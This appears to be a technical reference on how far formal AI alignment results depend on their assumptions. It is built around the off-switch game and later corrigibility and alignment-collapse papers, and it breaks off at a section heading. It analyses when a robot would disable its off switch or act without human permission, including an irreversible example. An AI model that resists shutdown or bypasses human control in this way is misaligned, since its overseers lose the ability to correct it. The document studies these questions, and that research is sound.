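# Reporting how far theoretical AI alignment results depend on their assumptions

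## What a formal alignment result claims, and the example used throughout

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some alignment papers report experiments on existing systems. In theoretical papers, researchers describe an idealized AI system mathematically, state assumptions about it and the humans around it, and prove that a system meeting those assumptions behaves well or badly. Real systems and humans rarely meet the assumptions exactly, so it matters whether the conclusion still holds when the assumptions are only nearly true. *Assumption sensitivity* is how much a result changes when researchers weaken, replace or drop one of its assumptions. A paper's *robustness section* is the part that reports assumption sensitivity.

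### The theorem as a conditional

A formal alignment result is a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, then the system behaves in a certain way". The word "proof" can make the result sound broader than that. In *The Off Switch*, the slides for a talk on work with three colleagues, the computer scientist Hadfield-Menell said he wanted incentive schemes for artificial agents with "provable guarantees" about the ability to shut them down. Such a guarantee covers only the cases in which every assumption holds. If an assumption fails, the conclusion may be false, or it may still be true for a reason the proof didn't use, and a correct proof doesn't show which.

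In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) describes a dilemma for "provably beneficial AI", an aim he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Strong assumptions let a theorist prove interesting results, but many AI agents people might build may not satisfy them. Weak assumptions fit more agents, but little follows from them. Neth allows that some set of assumptions might be "just right", though he doubts anyone yet knows enough about future AI agents to find it.

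The dilemma is most serious if an assumption must either hold or fail outright. A theorem that rests on a strictly false assumption can still be useful if its conclusion weakens gradually as the assumption fails. Neth would not accept this as a full answer, because a single failure of a powerful system to defer to humans could do irreversible harm, and a robot that defers almost always is not provably safe. A designer would still want to know how badly an assumption has to fail before the conclusion fails too.

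### Valid, true, and nearly true

A reader of such a theorem can ask whether the proof is valid, whether the assumptions are true, and how the conclusion changes when the assumptions are slightly false. Assumption sensitivity concerns only the last question.

A reader can check the logic of a proof from the paper alone, but whether its assumptions are true depends on what people and machines are like. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) call two assumptions in an earlier paper unrealistic, one about the shape of a robot's beliefs and one about the pattern of a human's mistakes. This objection to the truth of the assumptions may well be right, but it doesn't show whether the earlier conclusions would change under better ones. Finding out requires changing the assumptions and redoing the mathematics, as Wängberg and colleagues went on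 to do.

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the economist Solow observed that "all theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true". He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and asked that crucial assumptions at least be reasonably realistic. He applied this to the Harrod-Domar model, in which a growing economy balances on a knife-edge, so that if the savings ratio or the growth of the labour force slips slightly from the right value, either growing unemployment or prolonged inflation follows. Solow replaced the model's assumption that production always combines labour and capital in fixed proportions, and kept the others. Once firms could substitute one for the other, the economy could adjust to any given growth rate of the labour force and the knife-edge need not appear. His criticism did not depend on any mistake in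 the earlier algebra.

The physicist Pierre Duhem had made a stricter demand some decades before. *The Principle of Stability* (Fletcher, 2020) recounts his view that a deduction from an exact premise to an exact conclusion is of no use to a physicist until someone has also proved that the conclusion "remains approximately exact when the first is only approximately true". His reason was that measurement never gives an exact premise. A reading of 10°C on a thermometer accurate to 0.2°C fits a true temperature of 9.99°C or 10.01°C equally well, so a theory is informative about the experiment only if all the temperatures that fit the reading lead to practically the same prediction. Some deductions fail this test however good the instruments are. Jacques Hadamard had shown that when a particle slides without friction on a certain curved surface, arbitrarily small changes in its starting position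 and velocity can decide whether it stays within a bounded region forever or goes off to infinity. Duhem concluded that no physicist could ever use a prediction of which would happen.

Fletcher generalizes the demand into a rule that a result in a model justifies a conclusion about the world only if it also holds in all sufficiently similar models. Fletcher deliberately leaves "sufficiently similar" open, because what counts as similar depends on what experiments can detect, what researchers know from elsewhere and the aims of the inquiry. An alignment theorist must therefore choose which assumption to disturb and how, and defend that choice. Two people who disturb the same assumption differently may correctly calculate different sensitivities.

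A theorist can also answer the question about nearby models before anyone knows whether the assumptions are true. For example, they might show that a conclusion holds as long as a human errs less than one time in ten. Someone else can later measure how often humans err, and the two findings together determine whether the theorem applies.

### The off-switch game

The example used throughout this report is a small model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which analyses when a robot has a reason to let a human switch it off. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a major AI conference in 2017. It addresses the worry that a machine with a fixed objective cannot achieve it once switched off, and so has an incentive to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Theorists call an AI system's willingness to be corrected or shut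 down *corrigibility*.

Wängberg and colleagues list several proposals for getting an agent to allow itself to be shut down. A designer could try to make the agent indifferent to shutdown, keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, or give it a preference for being off. The off-switch game takes a different approach, in which the agent is uncertain about the human's preferences and believes the human knows them.

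The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering some action that would bring the human utility U, a number that is positive if the action is good for her and negative if it is bad. The robot's goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it does not know U and has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The human knows U but cannot simply write her preferences down for the robot. The robot moves first and has three choices:

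- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, an outcome to which the model assigns a utility of 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and leaving the decision to the human. She then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

The payoffs, which both players share, are as follows.

| Robot's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
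|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to defer by a quantity Δ (Delta), the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the better of the other two choices:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

E is the expected value under the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its utility is U. If Δ is positive, the robot does best by deferring, and if Δ is negative, it does better by acting or switching itself off.

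Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a perfectly rational human, one who lets the action go ahead whenever U is zero or more and switches the robot off whenever U is negative. It has two parts:

1. Δ is never negative, so deferring is never worse than the best alternative.
2. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, then Δ is strictly positive and deferring is the only best choice.

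The first part follows from comparing the choices for each possible value of U. If the action is good, a robot that defers still performs it and earns U. If the action is bad, the human stops the robot and it earns 0. Deferring therefore yields the larger of U and 0, while acting yields U and switching off yields 0. Since deferring is at least as good as either alternative for every value of U, it is also at least as good on average.

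The second part follows from writing out the size of the advantage. With a rational human, the formula for Δ reduces to the smaller of two quantities:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The quantity on the left is the gain from deferring instead of switching off, which is the expected benefit from actions that turn out good. The quantity on the right is the gain from deferring instead of acting, which is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents. Both are positive as long as the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain of the sign, deferring is only as good as the better of the other two options.

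Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the classical result in decision theory that free information has non-negative expected value. Someone who maximizes expected utility should not expect to do worse by learning something at no cost before choosing. In the game, the robot learns the sign of U from what the human does. If lightning switched the robot off at random, that would be no evidence about U, and the incentive to defer would disappear.

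The same paper follows Theorem 1 with a corollary that if the robot is certain of the value of U, deferring is optimal only when the human is rational. The preprint supports this with a formula for Δ whose two cases are swapped. As printed, the formula would make Δ zero or more whatever the human did, and the corollary would be false. Putting a known U into the definition of Δ gives π(U) · U when U is negative and −U · (1 − π(U)) when U is positive (a calculation made here). Neither expression can be above zero, and each reaches zero only if the human makes the rational choice, so the corollary is true. Correcting the slip confirms that the proof is valid, but adds no information about a robot that is uncertain of U and faces a human who errs.

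### The hotel example

Neth works through a numerical example that shows the size of the incentive. It comes from a 2019 book by Russell, who also co-wrote the off-switch paper. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice and does not know how much she would like it. Rob's belief about the utility of booking is uniform between −40 and 60, so every value in that range is equally likely.

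Booking without asking is worth 10, the average of the range, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob proposes the booking instead, there is a 60% chance that Alice's utility is positive, in which case she approves and the booking is worth 30 on average. In the other 40% of cases she rejects it, and the outcome is worth 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, so Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The formula from Theorem 1 gives the same result, since the veto spares Alice an average loss of 20 in 40% of cases, or 8 on average (the last two figures are arithmetic added here).

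Now suppose Rob is much more confident that Alice wants the hotel, with a belief uniform between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40. Alice approves with 90% probability, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Deferring is still Rob's best option, as Theorem 1 requires, but its advantage has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

The shrinkage comes from a shift in the range of Rob's belief, not from a drop in his uncertainty. Both of his beliefs are spread over a range of 100, so by the usual measure, the variance, he is exactly as uncertain about Alice's utility in the second case as in the first. But in the second case less of the range lies below zero, and that part reaches only to −10, so Alice's veto prevents less harm: an average loss of 5 in 10% of cases. For beliefs that follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise find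 that the incentive to defer grows with the spread of the belief and falls as its average moves away from zero.

Under Theorem 1, Rob defers whether his advantage from asking is 8 or 0.5, because both are positive. But both figures depend on Alice never giving the wrong answer, and the two cases could differ greatly in how sensitive they are to that assumption. If she mistakenly rejects a hotel she would have liked, the average loss is 30 in the first case, less than four times Rob's advantage. In the second case it is 45, which is ninety times the advantage (again, arithmetic added here). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human's rationality a "strong assumption" and untenable in many situations. The next question is whether Rob would still defer if Alice sometimes answered wrongly, and how often she could do so before he did better not to ask.

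## Listing the assumptions and finding where the proof uses them

Asking how often Alice may answer wrongly means changing one assumption of the off-switch theorem. Before changing it, an author needs a list of all the assumptions and a record of what each one does in the proof. Otherwise a change to one assumption may alter another unnoticed, or the author may spend weeks weakening a condition that the proof never used. The procedure has three steps:

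1. Collect the assumptions from the theorem, the definitions, the choice of model and the informal interpretation of the result.
2. Go through the proof and mark the step that uses each assumption.
3. For each marked step, ask whether a weaker condition would serve.

### Where assumptions are found

The off-switch theorem itself contains only two assumptions. The first is that the human is rational. The second, needed only for the strict claim that deferring is the robot's only best choice, is that the robot is unsure of the sign of U. The other assumptions are in the set-up.

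Some assumptions are part of the definitions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the human's policy π as a function of the action's true utility U, which by itself implies that she knows U. A definition can also contain most of a conclusion. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an assistant in a version of the game always waits for the human, even if she makes mistakes. The assistant's utility is defined to give the largest weight to a term that is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off. This term doesn't depend on how well the human decides, so her mistakes cannot change the result. The assumption to examine is that someone can build an agent with that utility, and Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the agent has learned the utility with small errors.

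Assumptions also come from the choice of model. In the payoff table of the off-switch game, an action is worth U whether the robot acts at once or asks first and gets approval, so asking does not reduce the payoff. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) state this assumption and three others directly below the definition of their own version of the game: the players share their payoffs, both players know the structure of the game, and the sets of states and observations are finite. Few readers would work out all four assumptions from the formulas.

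The informal interpretation of a proof can also add assumptions, as comparing the off-switch result with the value of free information does. Neth points out that the standard theorem on free information, I. J. Good's from 1967, requires an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An author who uses the comparison still has to check whether the off-switch proof needs both conditions.

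| Assumption | Where it enters | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The human is rational | Theorem | Sets π(U) to 1 when U is zero or more, and to 0 otherwise |
| The robot thinks U could have either sign | Theorem, for the strict claim | Makes both terms of the minimum positive |
| The human knows U | Definition of π | Lets her decision depend on the true U |
| The robot knows how the human decides | Definition of Δ | Puts her actual policy into the robot's calculation |
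| The robot's prior is correct | Formal model | Nothing |
| Asking is free | Payoff table | Makes an approved action worth the full U |
| There is one round | Order of moves | Makes switching off worth 0, with no future to lose |
| The robot maximizes expected utility | Definition of Δ | Turns the choice into a comparison of averages |
| The robot is certain to update by Bayes' rule | Analogy with free information | Nothing, if the human's decision takes effect automatically |

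This is a working list, which an author can later expand into the finished assumption table of a robustness section.

### Weaker conditions for the same steps

The assumption that the prior is correct is the easiest to remove. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's initial belief matches the distribution from which nature draws U. But the proof compares the robot's choices separately for each value of U, so its conclusion holds under any belief. The strict claim needs only a belief that gives positive probability to both positive and negative values of U.

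This seems to conflict with Carey's reply to the off-switch paper. According to *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Carey shows that the game's assurances rely on an error-free system, and that a robot with mistaken beliefs may evade human direction. In the original game, though, a mistaken belief about U does no damage unless the robot also thinks the human may err. Freedman and Gleave (2022) give an example with both conditions in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, where "CIRL" is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider framework that includes the off-switch game. In their example, a robot is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may conclude that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes.

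The rationality assumption contains two separate assumptions, that the robot believes the human is rational and that she actually is. The proof needs only the robot's *belief*, because Δ is an average under the robot's beliefs. Freedman and Gleave note that the human need not actually be rational. A robot that wrongly believes Alice is infallible will still defer to her, and will carry out a harmful action if she approves it by mistake. In that case the theorem about the robot's behaviour still holds, but the claim that deferring is good for Alice does not.

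Expected-utility maximization is also a stronger assumption than necessary. Deferring is never worse than the alternatives for any value of U, so it is a best choice for any robot that respects dominance, meaning that it never ranks an option below another that does no better in any case. The claim that deferring is strictly better needs a somewhat stronger assumption. Suppose Rob judges each option only by its worst outcome, and his belief about U is spread between −40 and 60. The worst outcome is −40 if he books outright and 0 if he does nothing or asks. Asking is still a best choice, but it ties with doing nothing (this report's calculation).

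Neth distinguishes two versions of deferring. If Alice's decision takes effect automatically, Rob never has to revise a belief, so the proof needs no assumption about how he updates. If Rob hears her answer and then chooses for himself, doubts about his own updating can give him a reason not to ask. Neth's list therefore includes an assumption about updating that the proof doesn't need when Alice's decision takes effect automatically and she is rational and informed. The updating assumption becomes relevant again once Rob has to interpret her answer or her answer may mislead him.

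### Losing a proof is not losing the theorem

If a step of the proof fails when an author drops an assumption, the theorem may still hold without that assumption. So for each weakened assumption, either someone has proved that the result survives, someone has refuted it with a counterexample, or nobody knows. A *counterexample under weakened assumptions* is a case that meets every assumption except one and where the conclusion is false.

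The result has been proved to survive some weakening of the assumption that the human is fully informed, and to fail when the assumption is weakened further. Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot has no useful information that the human lacks, there is always an optimal arrangement in which the robot defers every time, even if neither player knows the full state of the world.

If the robot has useful private information, the result can fail. Garber and colleagues prove this with an example about deleting files. The human's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot writes code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the robot knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

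| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human can't tell from its request which code it has written, so her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Always deferring is therefore no longer optimal, even though the human is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

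A simpler counterexample shows that the result depends on free feedback. If Rob believes the hotel's value is between −10 and 90, and asking loses 1 unit, then asking is worth 39.5 and booking outright is worth 40, so he books without asking (arithmetic added here).

It is less clear whether the theorem depends on the one-round assumption. In an example from Freedman and Gleave, the game lasts 100 rounds, and one action is worth −1 and another +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. It stays on because it has 99 more rounds to find something better. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", restores the result. However, their game also lets the robot ignore the human's answer, whereas in the original game a robot that defers is off once she presses the switch. Because the example changes both things, it doesn't establish that extra rounds alone would break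 the theorem.

A line of algebra can sometimes settle whether a result depends on an assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as a limitation that the human is the robot's only source of information. With another source, they write, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If the human is rational and informed, the robot already gets the larger of U and 0 by deferring, and no other source can improve on that. But a free source that always revealed the sign of U would do equally well, so deferring would no longer be the only best choice (again, a calculation made here). Adding a second human, which they leave to future work, is harder to assess because one must first specify whose utility the robot maximizes and who controls the switch.

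### Testing whether assumptions are independent

Changing one assumption at a time makes sense only if the others don't already imply it. Assumptions are *independent* if none of them follows from the others. To prove independence, an author finds, for each assumption, a case in which it fails and all the others hold. Economists use the same test on sets of axioms.

Take three invented conditions on how Alice answers proposals:

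- **A:** She never approves an action that would harm her.
- **B:** She always approves an action worth 10 or more.
- **C:** She is never less likely to approve a better action than a worse one.

| How Alice answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Rejects everything | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Approves actions worth exactly 5, or 10 and above, and rejects the rest | Holds | Holds | Fails |

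Each condition fails in a case where the other two hold, so the three are independent. But if we strengthen B so that Alice always approves any action with positive utility, C follows from A and the new B. Consider any two actions, one better than the other. If the worse one is harmful, she never approves it. If it isn't harmful, the better one has positive utility, so she always approves it. C holds in both cases. A paper that used the stronger B and dropped C would therefore not have weakened its assumptions by dropping it.

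Nayebi applies this method to two properties of an assistant, corrigibility and benefit to the human. One policy in the game meets the criteria for accepting shutdown but has negative expected utility. Another has positive expected utility but violates at least one of the criteria. Proving that a corrigible assistant is also beneficial therefore requires further assumptions. Nayebi assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

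Assumptions can be independent of each other even if the theorem doesn't need all of them. For example, the assumption that the prior is correct is independent of the assumption that the human is rational, but the off-switch proof doesn't use the assumption about the prior.

### An assumption with a single use

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) carry out the tracing procedure in an appendix to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They study why further training on a harmless task can damage a language model's safety behaviour. Under one theorem, moving the model's parameters in certain sensitive directions causes a loss of alignment that grows at least with the square of the distance. Under another, training pushes the parameters in those directions by an amount that grows with the square of time. Together, the theorems imply a loss that grows with the fourth power of time.

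Their first assumption is that, before the extra training, the model reproduces the desired distribution of responses exactly, for every alignment skill. They call this "stronger than necessary". Appendix C reports that the proofs use it only to obtain a lower bound on the loss near the starting point, and puts that bound in its place:

loss(d) ≥ ½ dᵀFd − C‖d‖³

Here d is a small change in the parameters, C is a constant, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's responses change in each direction. Springer and colleagues show that exact optimality and some smoothness together imply this bound, and they state that all three main results still hold under it.

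The appendix shows exactly what the strong assumption was for. It makes less progress on the loss theorem, which, according to its proof, "is precisely" the new assumption in another notation. The theorem about drift never used the strong assumption.

The new condition is also stricter than it looks. The model no longer has to match the desired responses exactly, but no small change in the parameters may improve any skill at a steady rate (this report's own deduction). Such a change would make the loss negative in proportion to its size, and the bound permits a negative loss only in proportion to the cube of the size, which is far smaller for tiny changes. A model whose developers traded one skill against another could easily fail this condition.

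The fourth-power result also needs rechecking. The distance the parameters travel can grow in proportion to time t, so the cubic term in the bound can be of order t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound on the loss may be negative early in training, which is the period the result concerns. The main proof has the same gap because it subtracts the same term. The status of the combined result under the weaker assumption is unknown unless someone controls the cubic term or shows that the constants leave a range of times in which the t⁴ term is larger.

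### What a proof assistant can check

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean's users can automate part of the search for unused assumptions with a linter, a tool that scans code for likely mistakes. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) describes a linter for Lean's mathematical library that checks whether each hypothesis of a theorem appears in a later hypothesis, the conclusion or the proof. If a hypothesis appears in none of these, the author can delete it and the proof will still work.

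A hypothesis that passes this check may still be unnecessary. In a forum discussion, members of the Lean community (2025) discussed a superfluous hypothesis that the linter had missed because the opening lines of the proof incidentally used it. The warning appeared once those lines were rewritten.

Authors can learn more by weakening a hypothesis and rechecking the proof. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024) does this with a theorem about vector spaces. Because the proof never divides by a scalar, the paper tries to extend the theorem to modules, a more general structure in which division may be impossible. Lean rejects the first step of the calculation, which swaps the order of two scalars. Assuming that scalars commute fixes that step, but the last step then fails because it needs a product of a scalar and an element to be zero only if one of them is zero. Lean accepts the original proof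 once that condition is added too.

Neither method detects an assumption built into a definition. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the software checks only the first. If someone formalized the off-switch theorem with a correct prior as an explicit hypothesis, the linter should flag that hypothesis as unused. It would not flag the assumption that feedback is free, because that assumption follows from two equal entries in the payoff table and is never stated as a hypothesis. To expose it, a person would first have to think of the cost of asking, then add a variable for that cost and a hypothesis setting it to zero. Deleting that hypothesis would then make Lean reject the step that depends on it.

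## Weakening an assumption by degrees, by calculation and by simulation

Theorem 1 implies that Rob should always ask Alice if she never errs. To find out how many mistakes Rob can tolerate, an author has to replace that assumption with one that contains a number. A *relaxation* replaces an assumption with a weaker one, often by letting it fail by a measured amount. The *breakpoint* is the size of violation at which the conclusion stops holding. Calculations below without a named source are this reference's own.

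### A human who errs at a fixed rate

Suppose Rob expects Alice to reject a good action with probability e and approve a bad one with the same probability, whatever the action is worth. Her real error rate may differ from e. Setting e to zero restores the original assumption.

Let G be the expected gain from good outcomes and L the expected loss from bad ones, the two quantities whose minimum gave Δ in Theorem 1. Rob's options are now worth:

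- **Acting:** G − L
- **Switching off:** 0
- **Deferring:** (1 − e)G − eL, because Alice lets through a share 1 − e of the gain and a share e of the loss

Deferring is at least as good as acting if (1 − e)G − eL ≥ G − L, which rearranges to e ≤ L/(G + L). It is at least as good as switching off if e ≤ G/(G + L). Both conditions hold up to the breakpoint:

e* = min(G, L) / (G + L)

When Rob's belief runs from −40 to 60, G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the breakpoint is 8/26, or 30.8%. When it runs from −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the breakpoint is 0.5/41, or 1.2%. Alice can therefore get almost a third of her answers wrong in the first case, but only about one in 82 in the second, before Rob does better by not asking.

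At the breakpoint, a rejection also stops changing Rob's decision. Deferring and booking lead to different outcomes only when Alice says no, so deferring is better only if the hotels she rejects have negative value on average. Under the second belief, with an error rate of 2%, Alice rejects 11.6% of proposals. Of those, 15.5% are hotels she would have liked, worth 45 on average, and the rest are worth −5 on average. A rejected hotel is therefore worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob expects to do better by booking it anyway.

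Neth obtains the same 1.2% by using Bayes' rule to work out what each answer implies about Alice's preferences. His error probability covers more than carelessness. A noisy channel may turn a yes into a no, and Alice may lie, deceive herself or mislead Rob for strategic reasons. Neth also points out that for any error rate above zero, a confident enough robot won't defer. The formula agrees, since e* falls to zero as L does. For beliefs that follow a bell curve, it falls very quickly:

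| Average of the belief, in standard deviations above zero | Breakpoint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.013% |

An author therefore can't report a single breakpoint for the off-switch theorem, because the breakpoint depends on the robot's belief. A robot whose mean estimate of an action's utility is three standard deviations from zero tolerates only about one wrong answer in 7,900 from the human.

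### What happens past the breakpoint

Neth accepts that Rob's choice not to defer to an unreliable human is rational given his belief, but argues that this is reassuring only if the belief is reasonable. Suppose Rob believes a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, but the hotels she actually faces are worth between −40 and 60, and she errs 5% of the time. Rob calculates that asking is worth 38.45 and booking 40, so he books. In fact, booking is worth 10 to Alice and asking would have been worth 16.7.

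Once Alice can err, whether Rob defers depends partly on how accurate his belief is. Neth considers this a serious problem because the game was attractive for not requiring designers to specify human preferences correctly in advance. Specifying the right initial belief about those preferences may be just as hard.

Higher stakes give no extra protection if the error rate is fixed. If every utility were a thousand times larger, G and L would both grow a thousandfold and e* would stay the same. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan against climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. A robot that was confident enough in the plan would go ahead without asking, just as Rob books the hotel, even though nobody could undo the result.

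Past the breakpoint, Rob may still be willing to listen to Alice. At an error rate of 2%, deferring to her is worth 39.68 to him, while hearing her answer and then choosing for himself is worth 40, because he would book regardless of what she said. Neth uses this case to distinguish valuing information from deferring. A test that recorded only whether the robot consulted the human would not detect its failure to defer.

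If the robot doesn't defer, it acts without permission when its average belief is positive and switches itself off when it is negative. Switching itself off is much less dangerous, so authors should say which happens at the breakpoint they report.

### Errors that depend on what is at stake

A fixed error rate makes Alice as likely to misjudge a wonderful hotel as a mediocre one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose a different relaxation in their own analysis of human error. They motivate it with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their human lets an action go ahead with probability

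π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

This is a logistic, or Boltzmann, rule. The noise parameter β is zero for a rational human, and her answers approach coin tosses as β grows. For a given β, she errs most often when little is at stake.

For a robot whose belief is a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as U rises, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is the benefit the robot expects because the human's answers depend on U, and the second is the loss it would expect if she overruled it at random. The paper plots Δ against σ and β for a negative, a zero and a positive average, with a black line where Δ is zero. When the average is zero, deferring is best for every σ and β. In the other two plots, the line separates robots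 that defer from robots that don't, and the toddler's car example falls in the corner where the robot is confident and the human is very noisy.

The same β can mean different error rates under different beliefs, so comparing this rule with a fixed rate takes another step. A wrong answer always costs |U|, either as a good outcome lost or as a bad one allowed. Let M be the expected cost of all the human's mistakes. Deferring is then worth G − M, and for any belief and any pattern of errors,

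Δ = min(G, L) − M

Rob should defer as long as the average loss from Alice's mistakes, M, is smaller than his advantage from asking a perfectly rational Alice. That advantage was 8 for the first belief and 0.5 for the second. If Alice has a fixed error rate e, M is e(G + L), which gives the earlier breakpoint.

With the logistic rule and the belief from −10 to 90, M reaches 0.5 when β is about 6.6. Alice then misjudges a hotel worth 5 about 32% of the time and a hotel worth 45 about 0.1% of the time. Her average error rate is 7.9%, more than six times the fixed rate Rob could tolerate. Rob can tolerate more errors here because her average mistake loses 6.3 in value instead of 41. For the belief from −40 to 60, the breakpoint is at a β of about 43, where her average error rate is 35.8%.

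Other patterns of error give breakpoints further apart still. The table shows the highest average error rate at which deferring remains a best choice.

| Where Alice's errors fall | Belief from −40 to 60 | Belief from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Only where most is at stake | 15.3% | 0.56% |
| Equally everywhere | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Logistic rule | 35.8% | 7.9% |
| Only where least is at stake | 56.6% | 14.1% |

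An author who knows only the average error rate can rely only on the first row, because the other rows require evidence about which decisions people get wrong. Theoretical ecologists have had a similar problem with models whose curves look nearly identical. The logistic rule is optimistic, because people may also err on important decisions when those are unfamiliar or hard to understand, as the toddler's would be.

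Wängberg and colleagues set out to remove both the bell curve and the logistic rule. They represent an erring human as a rational one who sometimes maximizes the opposite of her true utility. The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average utility of good actions and of bad ones, and the probability that the human judges each kind correctly. The human can therefore misjudge good actions and bad ones at different rates.

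Their main theorem and its corollary contain misprints. The theorem uses the probability that the human is right about a bad action, but it should use the probability that she is wrong, as the proof does. The corollary's condition for acting without asking can never hold, because neither of its terms can be positive. Deriving the condition again from the payoffs gives e₁G > (1 − e₂)L, where e₁ is the rate of wrongly rejecting good actions and e₂ is the rate of wrongly approving bad ones.

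In the corrected version, the two kinds of error have very different effects. If Rob's belief runs from −10 to 90 and Alice never approves a bad hotel, she can reject up to 1.2% of the good ones before asking becomes worse for Rob than booking. If she never rejects a good hotel, she can approve every bad one and asking is still no worse for him than booking. Rob then still defers, as the theorem concludes, but the off switch protects nobody because Alice never uses it.

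Wängberg and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as covering arbitrary patterns of irrationality. Their formula multiplies an average error rate by an average stake, which is correct only if, among the good actions and among the bad ones, the chance of error doesn't depend on the size of the stake. The logistic rule violates this condition. At a β of 6.6 and the second belief, Alice rejects 5.1% of good hotels and approves 32.7% of bad ones. With those rates, the five-number formula gives asking a value of 38.3, below the 40 from booking, although the two are actually equal. Weighting each error by its stake would correct the formula.

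### Theorems with error terms built in

In the off-switch game, an author can calculate the exact breakpoint. In more complicated models, authors usually instead prove a theorem that includes the errors and bounds the damage they can do. Nayebi's result on corrigible assistants has this form. The assistant's utility gives a large weight to waiting for the human, then successively smaller weights to keeping the off switch reachable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful.

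The single-round theorem allows two kinds of error. The utility the assistant has learned may differ from the intended one by up to ε_model, and its plan may fall short of the best available plan by up to ε_ctrl. A failure means that the assistant acts or switches itself off without waiting, lies, or incurs the penalty for irreversible effects. The theorem's bound is

Pr(failure) ≤ C (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

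C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins, which depend on the gaps between the weights. Halving both errors halves the bound, and wider margins reduce it.

Suppose, for such a bound, that the weights are 14, 8, 6, 4 and 1, usefulness ranges from −1 to 1, and every irreversible step incurs the full penalty. The margins are then 10, 6 and 2, and C is about 0.77. Even with perfect planning, keeping the bound at 1% requires a model error of at most 0.0033. Since the utility can reach 33, the learned utility must be accurate to about one part in ten thousand.

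That accuracy must hold in *every* possible history of the game, because the theorem limits the largest error. Nayebi's abstract describes utilities learned to a given mean-squared error, which is a weaker condition. Suppose the learned utility is wrong by 1 in one of 10,000 equally likely histories and exact in the others. Its mean-squared error is 0.0001, but its largest error is 1, and the bound on the probability of failure is about 3, which restricts nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. Developers normally measure average error on test data, so they could satisfy the abstract's condition without satisfying the theorem's.

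The version for many rounds is more fragile. It uses a discount factor γ, the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one, and requires each safety margin to exceed a quantity that grows with γ. Combined with the required order of the weights, this forces the assistant's γ below 1/11. The bound on failure also contains a factor that grows more than elevenfold with each added round, exceeding 16,000 after five rounds and 2.5 billion after ten.

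The many-round theorem also has a clause on net benefit to the human, which allows no error. It requires the assistant's worst expected usefulness, when no safety failure occurs, to be at least as large as the greatest usefulness possible in a single round. The first can at most equal the second, and in that case the permitted error is zero. In the 2026 version, Nayebi suggests that the many-round bound lets developers set tolerances for a particular deployment. They would first have to check that the bound stays below 1 for their discount factor and number of rounds.

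Once an upper bound on such an assistant's failure rate rises above 1, the proof gives no information about the real rate, which may still be low. Authors should therefore report the point where a guarantee becomes uninformative separately from a breakpoint, where the conclusion is known to become false.

### Designing a relaxation experiment

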